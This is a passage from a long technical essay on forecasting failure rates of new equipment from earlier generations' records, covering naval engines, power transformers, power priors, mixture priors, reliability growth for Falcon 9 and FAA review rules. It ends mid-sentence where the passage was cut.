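For security reasons, Moon and Choi published only scaled data. They used the Yeo-Johnson transformation, which makes skewed data more bell-shaped, so that the result would match priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They don't name the software or its settings. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the same transformation also rescales the data to that mean and standard deviation by default. The plots in Stan's case study run from −3 to 4, which fits that scaling.

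The data therefore probably had unit variance, so a forecast that ignored age, ship and engine type and always predicted the overall average would have an error of 1.00 on the full data set. The hierarchical model had an error of 0.948 on the ships it was fitted to, so it explained only about 10 percent of the variance. Its mean error of 0.923 on unseen types would be about 15 percent better than predicting the average, in squared terms. This comparison is rough because the few test ships may vary more or less than the fleet, and Moon and Choi did not report the plain average's error on them.

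A score near 1 could be close to the best possible. Suppose ships average one failure a year and their true rates vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rates contribute 0.25 to the variance of the yearly counts and chance contributes 1. A perfect forecast of every rate would remove only a fifth of the variance and score 0.89. Without the unscaled counts, nobody outside the navy can tell how much of the remaining error is chance. Moon and Choi expect the model to save at least several million dollars, but they don't show their calculation.

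The case study replaced the spline with a Gaussian process, another kind of flexible curve, and reached errors of about 0.56 to 0.59. These errors were measured on the data used to fit the model, and much of the gain may come from following each ship's own record, which a new ship does not have.

### Testing whether engines of one era are alike

Moon and Choi propose a way to improve on the general curve. If engineers know that a new engine resembles earlier types from the same era, the navy could use those types' fitted curves as the prior for the new ship. Moon and Choi did not run this forecast. They base their argument on the distances between the five types' fitted curves, which should be small for types of the same era.

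Types 2 and 3 date from the 1990s, types 4 and 5 from after 2010, and Moon and Choi place type 1 in between. The table shows where the most informative of the ten possible pairs ranked in each version of the study. The distances aren't comparable across versions because the scaling may have changed.

| Pair | Eras | September draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | both after 2010 | 0.255, 2nd closest | 0.046, 2nd closest |
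| 2 and 3 | both 1990s | 0.266, 3rd closest | 0.184, furthest apart |
| 2 and 5 | 1990s and after 2010 | 0.233, closest | 0.108, 5th closest |
| 1 and 5 | middle and after 2010 | 0.312, 8th closest | 0.043, closest |

In the draft, engines of the same era were alike. In the later version, the two recent types are still close, but the two types from the 1990s are further apart than any other pair. The whole pattern can be judged by adding the two same-era distances and ranking the total among those for all 15 ways of choosing two separate pairs from five types. Grouping by era gives the smallest total in the draft but only the ninth smallest in the later version, which is about as well as a random grouping would have done. Even the draft's result would occur by chance one time in 15, so five types could never have provided strong evidence.

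Moon and Choi suggest that the old engines diverged because their ships had worked in different seas and on different duties for decades. If so, era is a poor predictor of failures late in an engine's life, when they find that failures rise steeply.

Pooling may explain the later pattern better than era does. Types 1 and 5, the closest pair, have the fewest ships (6 and 4), while types 2 and 3, the furthest apart, have the most (27 and 43). Partial pooling draws types with little data towards each other. But the draft doesn't show this pattern, so the distances may just be unstable.

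Type 5 replaced type 2, and their curves were the closest of any pair in the draft, with type 5's shifted down. In the later version, type 5 is still the nearest type to type 2, but only by a small margin. A direct predecessor from another era may therefore be at least as informative as an unrelated engine from the same era.

The possible gain from knowing the era also looks small. If Moon and Choi measured the distance between curves in the usual way, as the square root of the summed squared differences at each age, no two of the five curves differ by more than 0.184 at any age. If a new type followed one of these curves exactly and the forecaster mistakenly used the most distant one, a typical error of 0.92 would rise to at most $\sqrt{0.92^2+0.184^2}$, or 0.94.

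### How much an era label could narrow a forecast

Using one similar type's curve as the prior would make the forecast overconfident, just as using a predecessor's full record does. Adding an era layer to the model is safer, because types then vary around their era's average and the forecast for a new type includes that variation.

The navy's five earlier engine types, with rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60 failures a year, show what this could achieve. Suppose the two best are recent and the other three are old, so that era separates them perfectly. On the log scale, the recent types average −2.10, which corresponds to 0.12 failures a year, and the older ones average −1.17, or 0.31. The standard deviation within eras, pooled over both, is 0.50 instead of the 0.67 found when era is ignored. Only three degrees of freedom remain, because the data now have to supply two averages, and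 the factor from Student's t distribution rises from 2.13 to 2.35. The 90 percent interval for a new recent type is

$$\exp\left(-2.10 \pm 2.35 \times 0.50\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{2}}\right) = 0.029 \text{ to } 0.52$$

Without era, the interval was 0.045 to 1.02. Including era lowers the central forecast from 0.21 to 0.12, but the interval still extends by a factor of 4.3 either way, compared with 4.8 before. The navy gets a better central forecast but hardly any more certainty, because the recent era includes only two types.

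The spread may also differ between eras. Stan's case study found that the two recent engine types in the South Korean data varied widely, while type 3 varied little, so a forecast that used the older engines' spread could understate the uncertainty. The case study lists the differing characteristics of each era as future modeling work.

### Why age and era are hard to separate

In the naval data, each engine type appears only over part of its life. When Moon and Choi did their work, engines built after 2010 were at most about ten years old and engines from the 1990s were 20 to 30 years old, so the two groups barely overlap in age. Moon and Choi call the newest engines "Early" and the oldest "Last", which makes sense only if the labels describe the ages covered by the records.

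Suppose the old engines each fail 0.40 times a year at age 25 and the new ones 0.10 times a year at age 5. If ageing explains the whole difference, the new engines will also reach 0.40 at age 25, and if the rate rises steadily, each will fail about five times in those 20 years. If era explains it, the new engines will stay at 0.10 and each will fail about twice. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the first implies a repair budget 2.5 times as large.

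A longer record helps but does not remove the problem. Calendar year equals build year plus age, so a trend in any one of them can pass for trends in the other two. If failures depend on all three through $f(\text{age}) + g(\text{build year}) + h(\text{calendar year})$, an analyst can add $c \times \text{age}$ to $f$ and $c \times \text{build year}$ to $g$, subtract $c \times \text{calendar year}$ from $h$, and get exactly the same fit for any value of $c$. To choose a value of $c$, the analyst has to make an assumption, such as that operating conditions did not change over the years.

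Missing repair records make the naval comparison less reliable. The data cover only repairs in the navy's own workshops, so they undercount early failures, which shipyards repair under a warranty that generally lasts up to five years. If engines of every era failed 0.20 times a year and the records missed half the failures in the first five years, a new type observed over its first eight years would appear to fail 0.14 times a year, about 30 percent less than an older type observed only later in life. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for technical progress.

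The gap also covers the years for which a buyer of new engines first needs a forecast. The records may still help plan the navy's own workshop hours if future warranties cover the same work, but they are not suitable for estimating how often the engines will break down.

The journal version, *Hierarchical spline for time series prediction* (Moon and Choi, 2021), also uses data from the 99 ships and still describes the model as accurate with different amounts of prior knowledge about the engine.

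### Power transformers before and after 1987

Production era can matter a great deal when it reflects a known change in design practice. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (2009), Hong, Meeker and McCalley studied 710 high-voltage transformers owned by a US energy company, 62 of which had failed by March 2008. Transformers usually fail when their paper insulation, which degrades with heat over decades, can no longer withstand the voltage.

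The company's engineers told Hong and colleagues that old transformers were overengineered and could last a very long time. Some from the 1930s were still in service. Competition among manufacturers had since forced down costs, and newer units were not as strong. They therefore split each manufacturer's transformers by installation year, with 1987 as the boundary.

Surviving transformers from the 1930s are weak evidence of durability by themselves, because those that failed early are gone. The company's records begin in 1980 and omit units that failed before then, a problem statisticians call left truncation. If half the transformers installed in 1950 had failed by 1980, the data would contain only the longer-lasting half, and an analyst who ignored this would overestimate how long old designs last.

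Hong and colleagues corrected for it in the likelihood. A transformer that was already $\tau$ years old in 1980 is in the data only because it survived to that age, so its contribution is conditional on having done so:

$$\text{failed at age } t:\ \frac{f(t)}{1-F(\tau)}, \qquad \text{still running at age } c:\ \frac{1-F(c)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the lifetime. A transformer installed in 1950 and still running in 2008 contributes only its survival from age 30 to 58.

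The Weibull shape was about 2.2 for the older group and 5.0 for the newer one, so the newer transformers wear out later in relative terms but much more suddenly. Lifetimes depended on the cooling system in the older group and on the manufacturer in the newer one. The table shows how each group would fail, as calculated from the fitted parameters.

| Group | Weibull scale (years) | Median life (years) | Failed by age 5 | Failed by age 20 |
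|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, natural oil flow, forced outside cooling | 127 | 108 | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| Older, forced oil flow, forced outside cooling | 93 | 79 | 0.15% | 3.3% |
| Newer, manufacturer A | 19 | 18 | 0.13% | 73% |
| Newer, other manufacturers | 29 | 27 | 0.01% | 14% |

An owner who forecast failures of the new transformers from those of the old ones would have expected 2 or 3 in 100 to fail within 20 years. The fitted figures for the new transformers are 14 in 100 for most manufacturers and 73 in 100 for manufacturer A. The owner would not have seen the difference in the first five years, because failures from ageing are extremely rare in every group at that stage.

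The lifetime estimates for older units are very uncertain. Those with natural cooling inside and out had an estimated scale of 346 years, with a 95 percent range from 121 to 994. Older units with no recorded cooling type had a scale of only 32 years, little better than the newer designs. The company may have lost the details mainly for units that had failed, which would make that group look worse than it was.

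The effects of era and manufacturer also cannot be fully separated, because manufacturer A's units all date from after 1990 and the study has no older ones for comparison. The newer group had only 10 failures from ageing, 6 of them among A's 46 units. If A's units were spread evenly in age up to 18 years, the two older curves in the table would predict less than half a failure among them. If the other 167 newer units were spread evenly up to 21 years, the older curves would predict one or two failures. Four occurred, and chance alone would produce four or more between 2 and 13 percent of the time. The data therefore leave little doubt that A's transformers were worse, but the case that newer designs in general were worse depends more on the engineers' account.

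This study separates age from era better than the naval one because it follows the fleet for 28 years. A transformer installed in 1975 is in the data from age 5 to 33, and one installed in 1990 from age 0 to 18, so the analyst can compare them at the same ages. The comparison assumes that transformers carried similar loads in the 1980s and the 2000s, and the company had no load histories to check this.

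The engineers' reasons support a boundary somewhere in the period but not the exact year. When Hong and colleagues tried other years, the forecasts for older transformers hardly changed, while those for the newer group changed more. The choice of 1987 was somewhat pessimistic. Moving the boundary to 1990 left only one failure among the newer units from manufacturers other than A and widened the prediction intervals. The newer group's forecasts also depended on the choice of distribution, because few of these units had reached the ages at which most would fail. The lognormal gave fewer failures than the Weibull.

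Hong and colleagues had too few failures to hold some back for a proper test, so they fitted the model to all the data. It reproduced the fraction of transformers that failed between 1994 and 2007 reasonably well, but it had been fitted to those same failures. One transformer with a high predicted risk failed as they were finishing the paper, which is encouraging but only a single case.

A buyer of new transformers would also have to account for early failures, which the study deliberately excludes. Seven units failed within five years of installation, apparently from defects, and Hong and colleagues counted them as censored, as if they had left the study in working order. That suits a forecast for units already in service, most of which are past the age when such defects cause failures, but not a forecast for a new batch. The records follow about 269 transformers from the day of their installation,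 so early defects may have caused up to 2.6 percent of them to fail, many times the 0.01 to 0.15 percent that the ageing curves give for the first five years.

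## How much weight to give an earlier generation, and when to drop it

An owner who replaces an engine often has one close predecessor to learn from instead of five comparable types. Even a very long record of that predecessor can give no information about how much one generation differs from the next. Suppose the navy's old engine failed 40 times in 200 unit-years. The navy knows that engine's failure rate well, at about 0.20 a year, but the successor could fail half as often or twice as often. The navy has to use other grounds to decide how much weight to give the old record, and once the new engines begin to fail, it needs a way to tell whether that weight was wrong.

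### Counting old data at a fraction

The standard way to discount a predecessor's record is the power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced around 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\lambda \mid \text{old data}) \propto L(\lambda \mid \text{old data})^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\lambda)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the analyst's prior before seeing any data, and it is usually vague. A power of 1 counts the old data in full, and a power of 0 ignores them. For $r_0$ failures in $T_0$ unit-years at a constant rate, the likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^{r_0}e^{-\lambda T_0}$, so raising it to the power $a_0$ multiplies both $r_0$ and $T_0$ by $a_0$. With $a_0 = 0.1$, 40 failures in 200 unit-years count as 4 in 20. The estimated rate is still 0.20 per unit-year, but its standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.10.

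Suppose the new engines then fail 6 times in their first 10 unit-years. The estimate is 46/210 = 0.22 failures per unit-year with the old record at full weight, 10/30 = 0.33 with a tenth of the weight, and 0.60 with none. The navy would then expect about 11, 17 or 30 failures from ten engines over the next five years.

The same method works for equipment that either succeeds or fails. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the update, in which the analyst multiplies the old successes and failures by the power and adds them to the new ones. Suppose a rocket's predecessor failed on 5 of 100 flights and the new rocket failed on one of its first two. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the estimated failure probability is 50 percent if the analyst ignores the predecessor, 15 percent if its flights count a tenth and 6 percent if they count in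 full. The FAA's 0-to-1 weights for earlier flights work in much the same way. *From priors to performance* (2026) notes in its comparison of methods that an analyst with several old generations can give each its own power. An engine from two generations back can then count less than the direct predecessor.

### What a discount assumes

The choice of a tenth looks arbitrary, but it amounts to a claim about how much the two generations differ. If the logarithms of successive generations' rates typically differ by $\sigma$, that adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of about $1/r_0$ in the logarithm of the old rate. The old record is then worth $r_{\text{eff}}$ failures in forecasting the new engine, where

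$$\frac{1}{r_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{1}{r_0} + \sigma^2$$

Discounting 40 failures to 4 therefore corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.47, which means the new rate has about a two in three chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the old one, and a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of 2.5. Engineers can discuss that claim more easily than a power of 0.1. The navy's five earlier types had a spread of 0.67, which would make the old record worth only about 2 failures. A direct predecessor should resemble its successor more than an unrelated type does, so 4 is defensible, but 20 would need strong evidence that the redesign changed little.

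Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the best fixed power for a known difference between old and new. For a model with one parameter, such as a failure rate, it is

$$a_0^* = \frac{1}{2N_0D+1}$$

where $N_0$ is the amount of old data and $D$ measures how far apart the two products are, per unit of data. For two constant failure rates, $D = \lambda_0\ln(\lambda_0/\lambda) - \lambda_0 + \lambda$ per unit-year. The table applies the formula to the navy's 200 unit-years at 0.20 failures a year.

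| New engine's true rate | Best power | Old record then counts as | Most that any predecessor record could count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.73 | 145 unit-years | 533 unit-years |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 64 unit-years | 93 unit-years |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 23 unit-years | 26 unit-years |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 8 unit-years | 8 unit-years |

The last column is $1/(2D)$, the limit that the value of the old record approaches as the record gets longer. If the new engine fails 50 percent more often than the old one, even a thousand years of experience with the old engine is worth no more than 26 unit-years with the new one. The derivation assumes a large sample and far more new data than borrowed data, so these figures are rough for an engine with few failures.

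The formula requires the new engine's true rate, which is what the navy wants to find out, but an approximate power is good enough. Reznik measured forecasts by the probability they gave to what happened. Using twice the best power lowers that probability by a factor of about 1.2, on a logarithmic average. A tenfold error matters much more if it gives the old data too much weight. If the best power is 0.1, counting the old data in full lowers the probability by a factor of 28, while counting them at a hundredth of their full weight lowers it by a factor of only 2. An owner in doubt should therefore choose the smaller weight.

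Reznik also found that discounting the whole old record is better than keeping a small part of it at full weight. The navy should therefore discount all 200 of its unit-years rather than throw away 180 of them, unless the part it keeps is more relevant, such as the years after a major modification. Another of Reznik's results is that the power can stay fixed as new data arrive, because the old record's share of the total shrinks. After the new engines have run for 100 unit-years, 20 borrowed unit-years make up only a sixth of the total.

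### Checking the new record against the old

Before combining two records, an analyst can check how probable the new one was under a prior based on the old one. Statisticians call a serious mismatch prior-data conflict. The negative binomial formula gives about a 2 percent chance of 6 or more failures in 10 unit-years with the old record at full weight, and about 4 percent at a tenth of that weight.

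Discounting helped so little because both priors expected 2 failures, and most of the variation around 2 is chance, which no discount affects. Reducing the old record to a hundredth of its weight, or 0.4 failures in 2 unit-years, would raise the figure to 11 percent. An analyst who had set a threshold of 5 percent in advance would find a conflict at both full and one-tenth weight, so they should not treat 0.33 as a safe compromise.

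The check doesn't show whether the failures came from a worse design, a bad batch of parts, inexperienced crews or bad luck, so the navy would have to take the failed engines apart to find out. If five of the six had the same faulty seal, the old record could still be a good guide to every other cause of failure.

Improvement takes longer to detect than deterioration. If the new engines never failed, they would have to run for about 16 unit-years before the probability of seeing no failures fell below 5 percent under the full prior, or 22 under the discounted one. An improved engine may therefore look consistent with its predecessor for years.

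### Letting the data set the discount

If the navy picks its discount after seeing the six failures, it uses them twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. A data-driven method makes this choice part of the model, for example by giving $a_0$ its own prior and updating it along with the failure rate. These methods dominate research in medicine, where analysts use adult trials to help judge a drug in children. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 184 Bayesian methods in papers published up to June 2025. Of these, 164 let the data adjust the weight and 20 fixed it in advance. The count shows which kinds of method researchers have been developing, not which work best, and the review left out papers that used only simple pooling or standard Bayesian methods.

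With few failures, the data have little influence on the weight. If the navy starts by treating every power between 0 and 1 as equally likely, six failures in ten unit-years lower the average power only from 0.50 to 0.45, and the estimated failure rate is 0.27. This method is meant to reduce the weight when the old and new data conflict, but here it gives the old engine more weight than a fixed power of 0.1 does. The six failures are most probable at a power of about 0.03, but only about twice as probable there as at full weight.

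Wang and colleagues warn that unusual new data can also shift the weight in the wrong direction. This risk is greatest early in service, when an owner most needs the forecast. If a bad engine runs well for its first few months, a data-driven method will give more weight to the predecessor's good record and take longer to correct its forecast.

Reznik reviews proofs that, as the data grow, the data-driven power shrinks to zero if the products differ at all, but does not reach 1 if they don't. In Reznik's analysis the first result is harmless, because the best fixed power also goes to zero as the old record grows, while the number of unit-years that record contributes stays near the limit of $1/(2D)$. The second result is a loss, because the method throws away good data.

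A fixed discount can work well. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) compares a fixed power prior with a data-driven method (BHUC) in simulated drug trials that share information between two diseases. Across 5,000 simulations in which the diseases responded differently, a fixed power of 0.9 did about as well as BHUC for one disease and only slightly worse for the other. The reason to prefer BHUC is therefore its worst-case guarantee rather than better average results. Drug dosing is only indirect evidence for equipment forecasting, but an owner with a handful of failures probably does better to fix the discount in advance, have engineers justify it and report the forecast at two or three other values.

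### Allowing for the possibility that the old data do not apply

A power prior treats every old failure as partly relevant. Sometimes the real doubt is whether the old record is relevant at all, because a redesign either left the main weakness in place or removed it. A mixture prior represents this doubt directly. It gives probability $\omega$ to the old record and the rest to a vague prior:

$$\pi(\lambda) = \omega\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\lambda) + (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\lambda)$$

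The weight on the old record changes with new data. The odds in favour of the old record are multiplied by the probability of the new data under that record, divided by their probability under the vague prior (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025, *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*).

The table shows how this works for the navy if it starts at $\omega = 0.5$. The old record counts in full when it applies, and the vague prior is equivalent to observing 1 failure in 5 unit-years.

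| Failures in first 10 unit-years | New record alone | Old record in full | Old record at a tenth | Mixture | Probability that the old record applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1% |

With ten failures, the mixture gives the old engine almost no weight, while the power prior still pulls the estimate down by half. The mixture's result in the top row is less reassuring. It halves the estimate after a year without failures, even though such a year is not unusual for ten engines as good as the old ones. It does this because the vague prior allows for rates close to zero, which makes a first year without failures look like strong evidence against the old record.

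The vague part is therefore a real assumption, and making it as vague as possible gives the old record more weight, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. Suppose the alternative to the old record is a prior with a mean of 20 failures per engine per year. Most of its probability is on absurd rates, so it predicts six failures badly, and the probability that the old record applies rises to 74 percent instead of falling to 32. In a hypothetical trial that Ratta and colleagues analysed, an almost infinitely vague alternative left the old data at full weight however much the old and new data disagreed.

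Ratta and colleagues recommend choosing $\omega$ and the vagueness of the alternative together, because a lower initial weight can offset a vaguer alternative. If an engineer gives $\omega$ without knowing the alternative, the number has no definite meaning. In the navy's case, starting $\omega$ at 14 percent instead of 50 would bring the result after six failures back to 32 percent.

Car electronics engineers used a mixture of this kind long before it became common in medicine. In 1997 Kleyner and colleagues combined the test record of similar earlier products with a flat prior to reduce the number of units a manufacturer had to test. They called the weight of the old record the knowledge factor. Suppose a manufacturer must show a 90 percent probability that a new module's failure rate is below 5 percent, and the previous module failed 2 of 100 tests. Without the old record, the new module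 must pass 44 tests without a failure. With a knowledge factor of 0.1 it must pass 31, and with 0.5 it must pass 15.

Running fewer tests makes a bad product more likely to pass. A new module that fails 10 percent of the time has a 1 percent chance of passing 44 tests in a row, but a 21 percent chance of passing 15. With 15 tests, much of the evidence for the module's reliability comes from the knowledge factor, which is a judgement about its similarity to the earlier generation.

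Lee, Lee and other engineers at the South Korean defence company LIG Nex1 tried to make that judgement more systematic for one-shot devices, which work once or not at all. In *A Study of Economical Sample Size for Reliability Test of One-Shot Device*, they calculated the weight to give similar products by comparing their essential functions with those of the new device. This makes the weight easier to check, but two devices with the same functions can fail for different reasons. Similarity in materials, loads and manufacturing would be a better guide to failure.

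### Borrowing the shape and not the level

Analysts often trust one feature of the old record more than the rest. The forecast of cracked steam-generator tubes used only the Weibull shape from other plants. Engineers often reuse only the shape after a redesign that strengthens a part but leaves its failure mechanism, such as fatigue, unchanged. In both cases, the new data determine the scale.

ReliaWiki's *Bayesian-Weibull Lognormal Prior Example* describes a test of 18 prototypes of a modified product. Two failed, at 1,180 and 1,842 hours, and the other 16 were still running when the test ended at 2,000 hours. Failure analysis showed that both had failed in the same way as earlier versions of the product. Five tests of those versions had given Weibull shapes of 1.7, 2.1, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.5. The manufacturer fitted a lognormal prior to those shapes and combined it with the prototype data, which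 gave a shape of 2.4, a scale of about 5,300 hours and a 77 percent chance of surviving 3,000 hours, with a lower 90 percent bound of 51 percent. The prototype data alone give a maximum likelihood shape of 3.4 and a 63 percent chance of survival, but two failures are too few to estimate the shape reliably.

The method suits cases with few failures. ReliaSoft's *Weibull-Bayesian with Prior Information on Beta* applies it to a textbook data set with 6 failures among 1,703 units. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) uses a similar structure to plan tests, in which all earlier and current tests share one shape parameter but the scale can vary from test to test.

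Even when the failure mode is the same, the shape can be very uncertain. The five earlier shapes in the ReliaWiki example range from 1.7 to 3.5, although some of that spread may be sampling error. If the analyst fixed the shape at 1.7, the two prototype failures would imply a 79 percent chance of surviving 3,000 hours and a 47 percent chance of surviving 6,000. At 3.5, the chances would be 61 percent and 0.4 percent. A prior that covers the whole range is much safer than a single borrowed value, especially for forecasts well past the end of the test.

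Differences between users can also change the shape, even when the failure mechanism stays the same. Suppose a part has a shape of 3 in the laboratory, where every unit carries the same load. The variance of the logarithm of a Weibull lifetime is $\pi^2/(6\beta^2)$, or 0.18 for this part. If customers' workloads vary with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.5, that adds 0.25, and the combined spread matches a shape of about 1.9. Failures are therefore much more scattered in the field than in the laboratory. More consistent manufacturing, by contrast, raises the shape.

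In the power transformers studied by Hong and colleagues, old and new designs both failed as their insulation aged, but the newer ones had a Weibull shape parameter more than twice as large. An analyst who used the old shape would have spread the new units' predicted failures over far too many years. The method also fails if the redesign introduces a new failure mode. ReliaSoft's *Bayesian Weibull analysis* describes a redesigned device whose few test failures had the same modes as the original's, which justifies using the original's shape. If a new mode appears, the analyst should model it separately, without the old shape.

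### When the old record is itself unreliable

The methods so far assume that the old data are accurate and assess only their relevance. But the maker of a consumer product may know little about how customers used the previous model. *Estimating the Reliability of a New Consumer Product Using User Survey Data* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, proposes surveying people who own an older generation. It combines the survey with reliability tests of that generation to form a prior, then updates the prior with tests of the new product.

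Survey respondents report how often the device was dropped or otherwise exposed to damage, and whether it failed. Drops differ in severity, so the method converts them to an equivalent number of standard drops. For example, if damage grew with the cube of the height, one fall from 1.5 metres would count as 3.4 falls from one metre. People also misremember, so the method adjusts their answers for bias using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is the quantity $D$ in Reznik's formula.

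The dissertation tests the approach on simulated data for an imaginary handheld device that cracks when dropped. This test can show that the calculations give the right answer when their assumptions hold, but not whether real customers' errors follow the assumed pattern or whether a real new model resembles the old one closely enough.

### Borrowing the rate of improvement

New equipment often gets more reliable as engineers find and fix its faults, so a forecast based on its first failures can be too pessimistic. Reliability growth models describe this improvement. In 1964 J. T. Duane observed that a plot of aircraft equipment's cumulative mean time between failures against total operating time, both on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line. If the line has slope $\beta$ (not the Weibull shape parameter), the current mean time between failures is $1/(1-\beta)$ times the cumulative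 one. With a slope of 0.4, a fleet that has averaged 300 hours between failures since its introduction now has a mean time between failures of 500 hours.

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied a similar model to a rocket. They wanted to know whether Falcon 9 could become safe enough for NASA's requirement of at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew during ascent. In their model, the probability that flight number $T$ fails is

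$$p_T = \alpha\,T^{-\beta}$$

when the rocket is improving. A second formula covers the case in which it is getting worse. The first-flight failure probability $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Everett and Dezfuli thus borrowed nothing from earlier rockets about the starting level, only the rate of improvement. The growth parameter $\beta$ had a triangular prior from −0.5 to 1 with a peak at 0.45, because they estimated values of 0.41 for the Space Shuttle and 0.50 for both Atlas V and Delta IV. At 0.45, doubling the number of flights reduces the failure probability by 27 percent, and halving it takes nearly five times as many flights.

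Falcon 9 had flown 18 successful missions and then failed on the nineteenth. Judged on those flights alone, it would seem to be getting slightly less reliable. Combining the flight data with the prior gave a mean reliability of 93.8 percent for flight 20, with a 90 percent range from 83.9 to 99.1 percent, and about 95 percent for flight 40. If the escape system saved the crew in 85 percent of failures, the rocket would need to be 99.3 percent reliable to meet NASA's requirement. The model put the chance of that at 3 percent on flight 20 and 6 percent on flight 40. Even with no more failures, the mean forecast would not reach 99.3 percent until flight 129.

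Everett and Dezfuli also calculated what the model would have forecast before each earlier flight. The early forecasts were too pessimistic because of the uniform prior on $\alpha$. By the eighth flight, the forecast was more optimistic than the full 19-flight record supports, and the failure then made it less optimistic.

The run of successes they called unlikely did happen. Falcon 9 did not lose another mission in flight until July 2024, more than 300 launches later, although one rocket exploded on the pad in 2016 during fuelling for a test. The forecast was much too low for those years. One rocket is weak evidence against a model that gave such a run a small chance, but the model had two clear limitations. It treated all 19 flights as a single vehicle, although they covered Falcon 9 v1.0 and v1.1, which the FAA considers significantly different designs. It also made improvement depend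 only on the number of flights, so it gave the same forecast for a company that redesigned its rocket as for one that merely kept flying it. The growth rate borrowed from other rockets was too low for Falcon 9, but a borrowed rate could just as easily be too high, because Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV all flew long enough to have a growth rate, while programmes that fail to improve often end early.

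### The FAA's check after a failure

A forecaster also needs a rule for when to reconsider the method itself. The FAA's draft circular on rocket failure probabilities offers one, for use whenever a vehicle fails after an earlier failure. Let $N$ be the number of flights from the previous failure to the latest one and $P_F$ the failure probability that the operator had predicted for the latest flight. The operator should re-examine the method if

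$$N < \frac{1}{1.5\,P_F}$$

The circular's example is a two-stage rocket whose first stage failed on flights 3 and 40 and whose second stage failed on flight 10. Before flight 40, the operator had predicted a 5 percent failure probability for the first stage and 8 percent for the whole rocket. For the first stage, $N$ is 40 − 3 = 37 and the threshold is 1/(1.5 × 0.05) = 13.3. For the whole rocket, $N$ is 40 − 10 = 30 and the threshold is 8.3. Both values of $N$ are well above their thresholds, so the operator can keep its method.

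The test gives many false alarms. If the predicted 5 percent is exactly right, the chance that the next failure comes within 13 flights of the last is $1-0.95^{13}$, or 49 percent, so a perfect forecast would trigger a review after about half of all failures. If the true probability were 10 percent, twice the prediction, a review would follow 75 percent of failures. The rule would therefore be a poor way to discard forecasts automatically. The FAA intends it as a checkpoint that prompts a review of the criteria and weights without prescribing the result, so false alarms take only some of the engineers' time.

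The test uses only the latest two failures, so it quickly detects when a reliable rocket starts to fail often, but it ignores the rest of the record, which also bears on the overall failure rate. An owner of engines could run it alongside a conflict check on the whole record. In the FAA's example, the rocket failed 3 times in 40 flights, close to the 3.2 failures expected at an 8 percent failure rate, so the two checks agree.

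### Dropping the earlier generation

The FAA suggests comparing beta distributions, as it does when forming groups, to show that a new vehicle's record differs enough from those of similar vehicles to drop them. It doesn't set a number of flights for this. For new operators outside the high-risk group, the comparison set had 9 failures in 53 flights. A rocket would need about a dozen flights without a failure to have a 95 percent probability of being more reliable than that set.

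After 12 straight successes, the estimated failure probability is 14 percent with the comparison set at full weight and 4 percent without it, so one more success could cut the official risk by more than two thirds if it led the operator to drop the set. An operator that ran the comparison after every flight would also have many chances to pass it by luck. Giving the set a tenth of its full weight from the beginning avoids the sudden change, since the estimate is then 8 percent after 12 successes and falls gradually with each further success.

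As a safeguard in the other direction, the FAA says the predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the vehicle's own failure frequency. Under that rule, estimates of 0.22 and 0.33 for the navy's new engine would be too low, and the prediction would have to be at least 0.60. The rule suits a regulator protecting people on the ground, because in that job underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it. It would be expensive for an owner buying spares, who would have to budget for an engine with an unlucky first year as if it were a bad engine until its record improved.

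## Turning engineering judgement into probabilities

All the forecasts so far have needed a number that failure records don't contain, such as the weight to give a predecessor's data or the effect of a new bearing. Engineers often have good grounds for estimating these numbers because they know which parts of the new engine changed, which known faults the maker fixed, and whether the factory has built anything similar before. A production era is only a rough substitute for this knowledge.

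Revie (2008), in *Evaluation of Bayes Linear Modelling to Support Reliability Assessment During Procurement*, retells a story from a British defence conference. One country bought a fleet of aircraft from another and ordered spares based on the seller's failure records. The seller had flown them from aircraft carriers, where undercarriages failed often and air filters rarely did. The buyer flew them in a desert, ran out of air filters and was left with a surplus of spare undercarriages. The records were accurate, but someone who knew both environments should have adjusted them for the desert.

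The navy can make similar corrections to its old engine's record of 40 failures in 200 unit-years. Suppose 10 of those failures came from a seal that the maker has since redesigned. If the new seal works, the failure rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 a year. An engineer who has seen the test results and gives the seal an 80 percent chance of working would forecast 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the engines will come from a new factory, and its managers expect 50 percent more failures in the first year, the first-year forecast is 0.24. Both adjustments are larger than the statistical uncertainty in the old rate, which is about 0.03, so the accuracy of the forecast depends mainly on the engineer's and managers' estimates.

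### Asking for quantities an engineer can picture

Few engineers have any feeling for a Weibull shape of 2.4. Most can picture ten pumps in a hundred coming back to the workshop, and say roughly when that will happen. If $t_{10}$ is the age by which 10 percent of units fail, the Weibull distribution becomes

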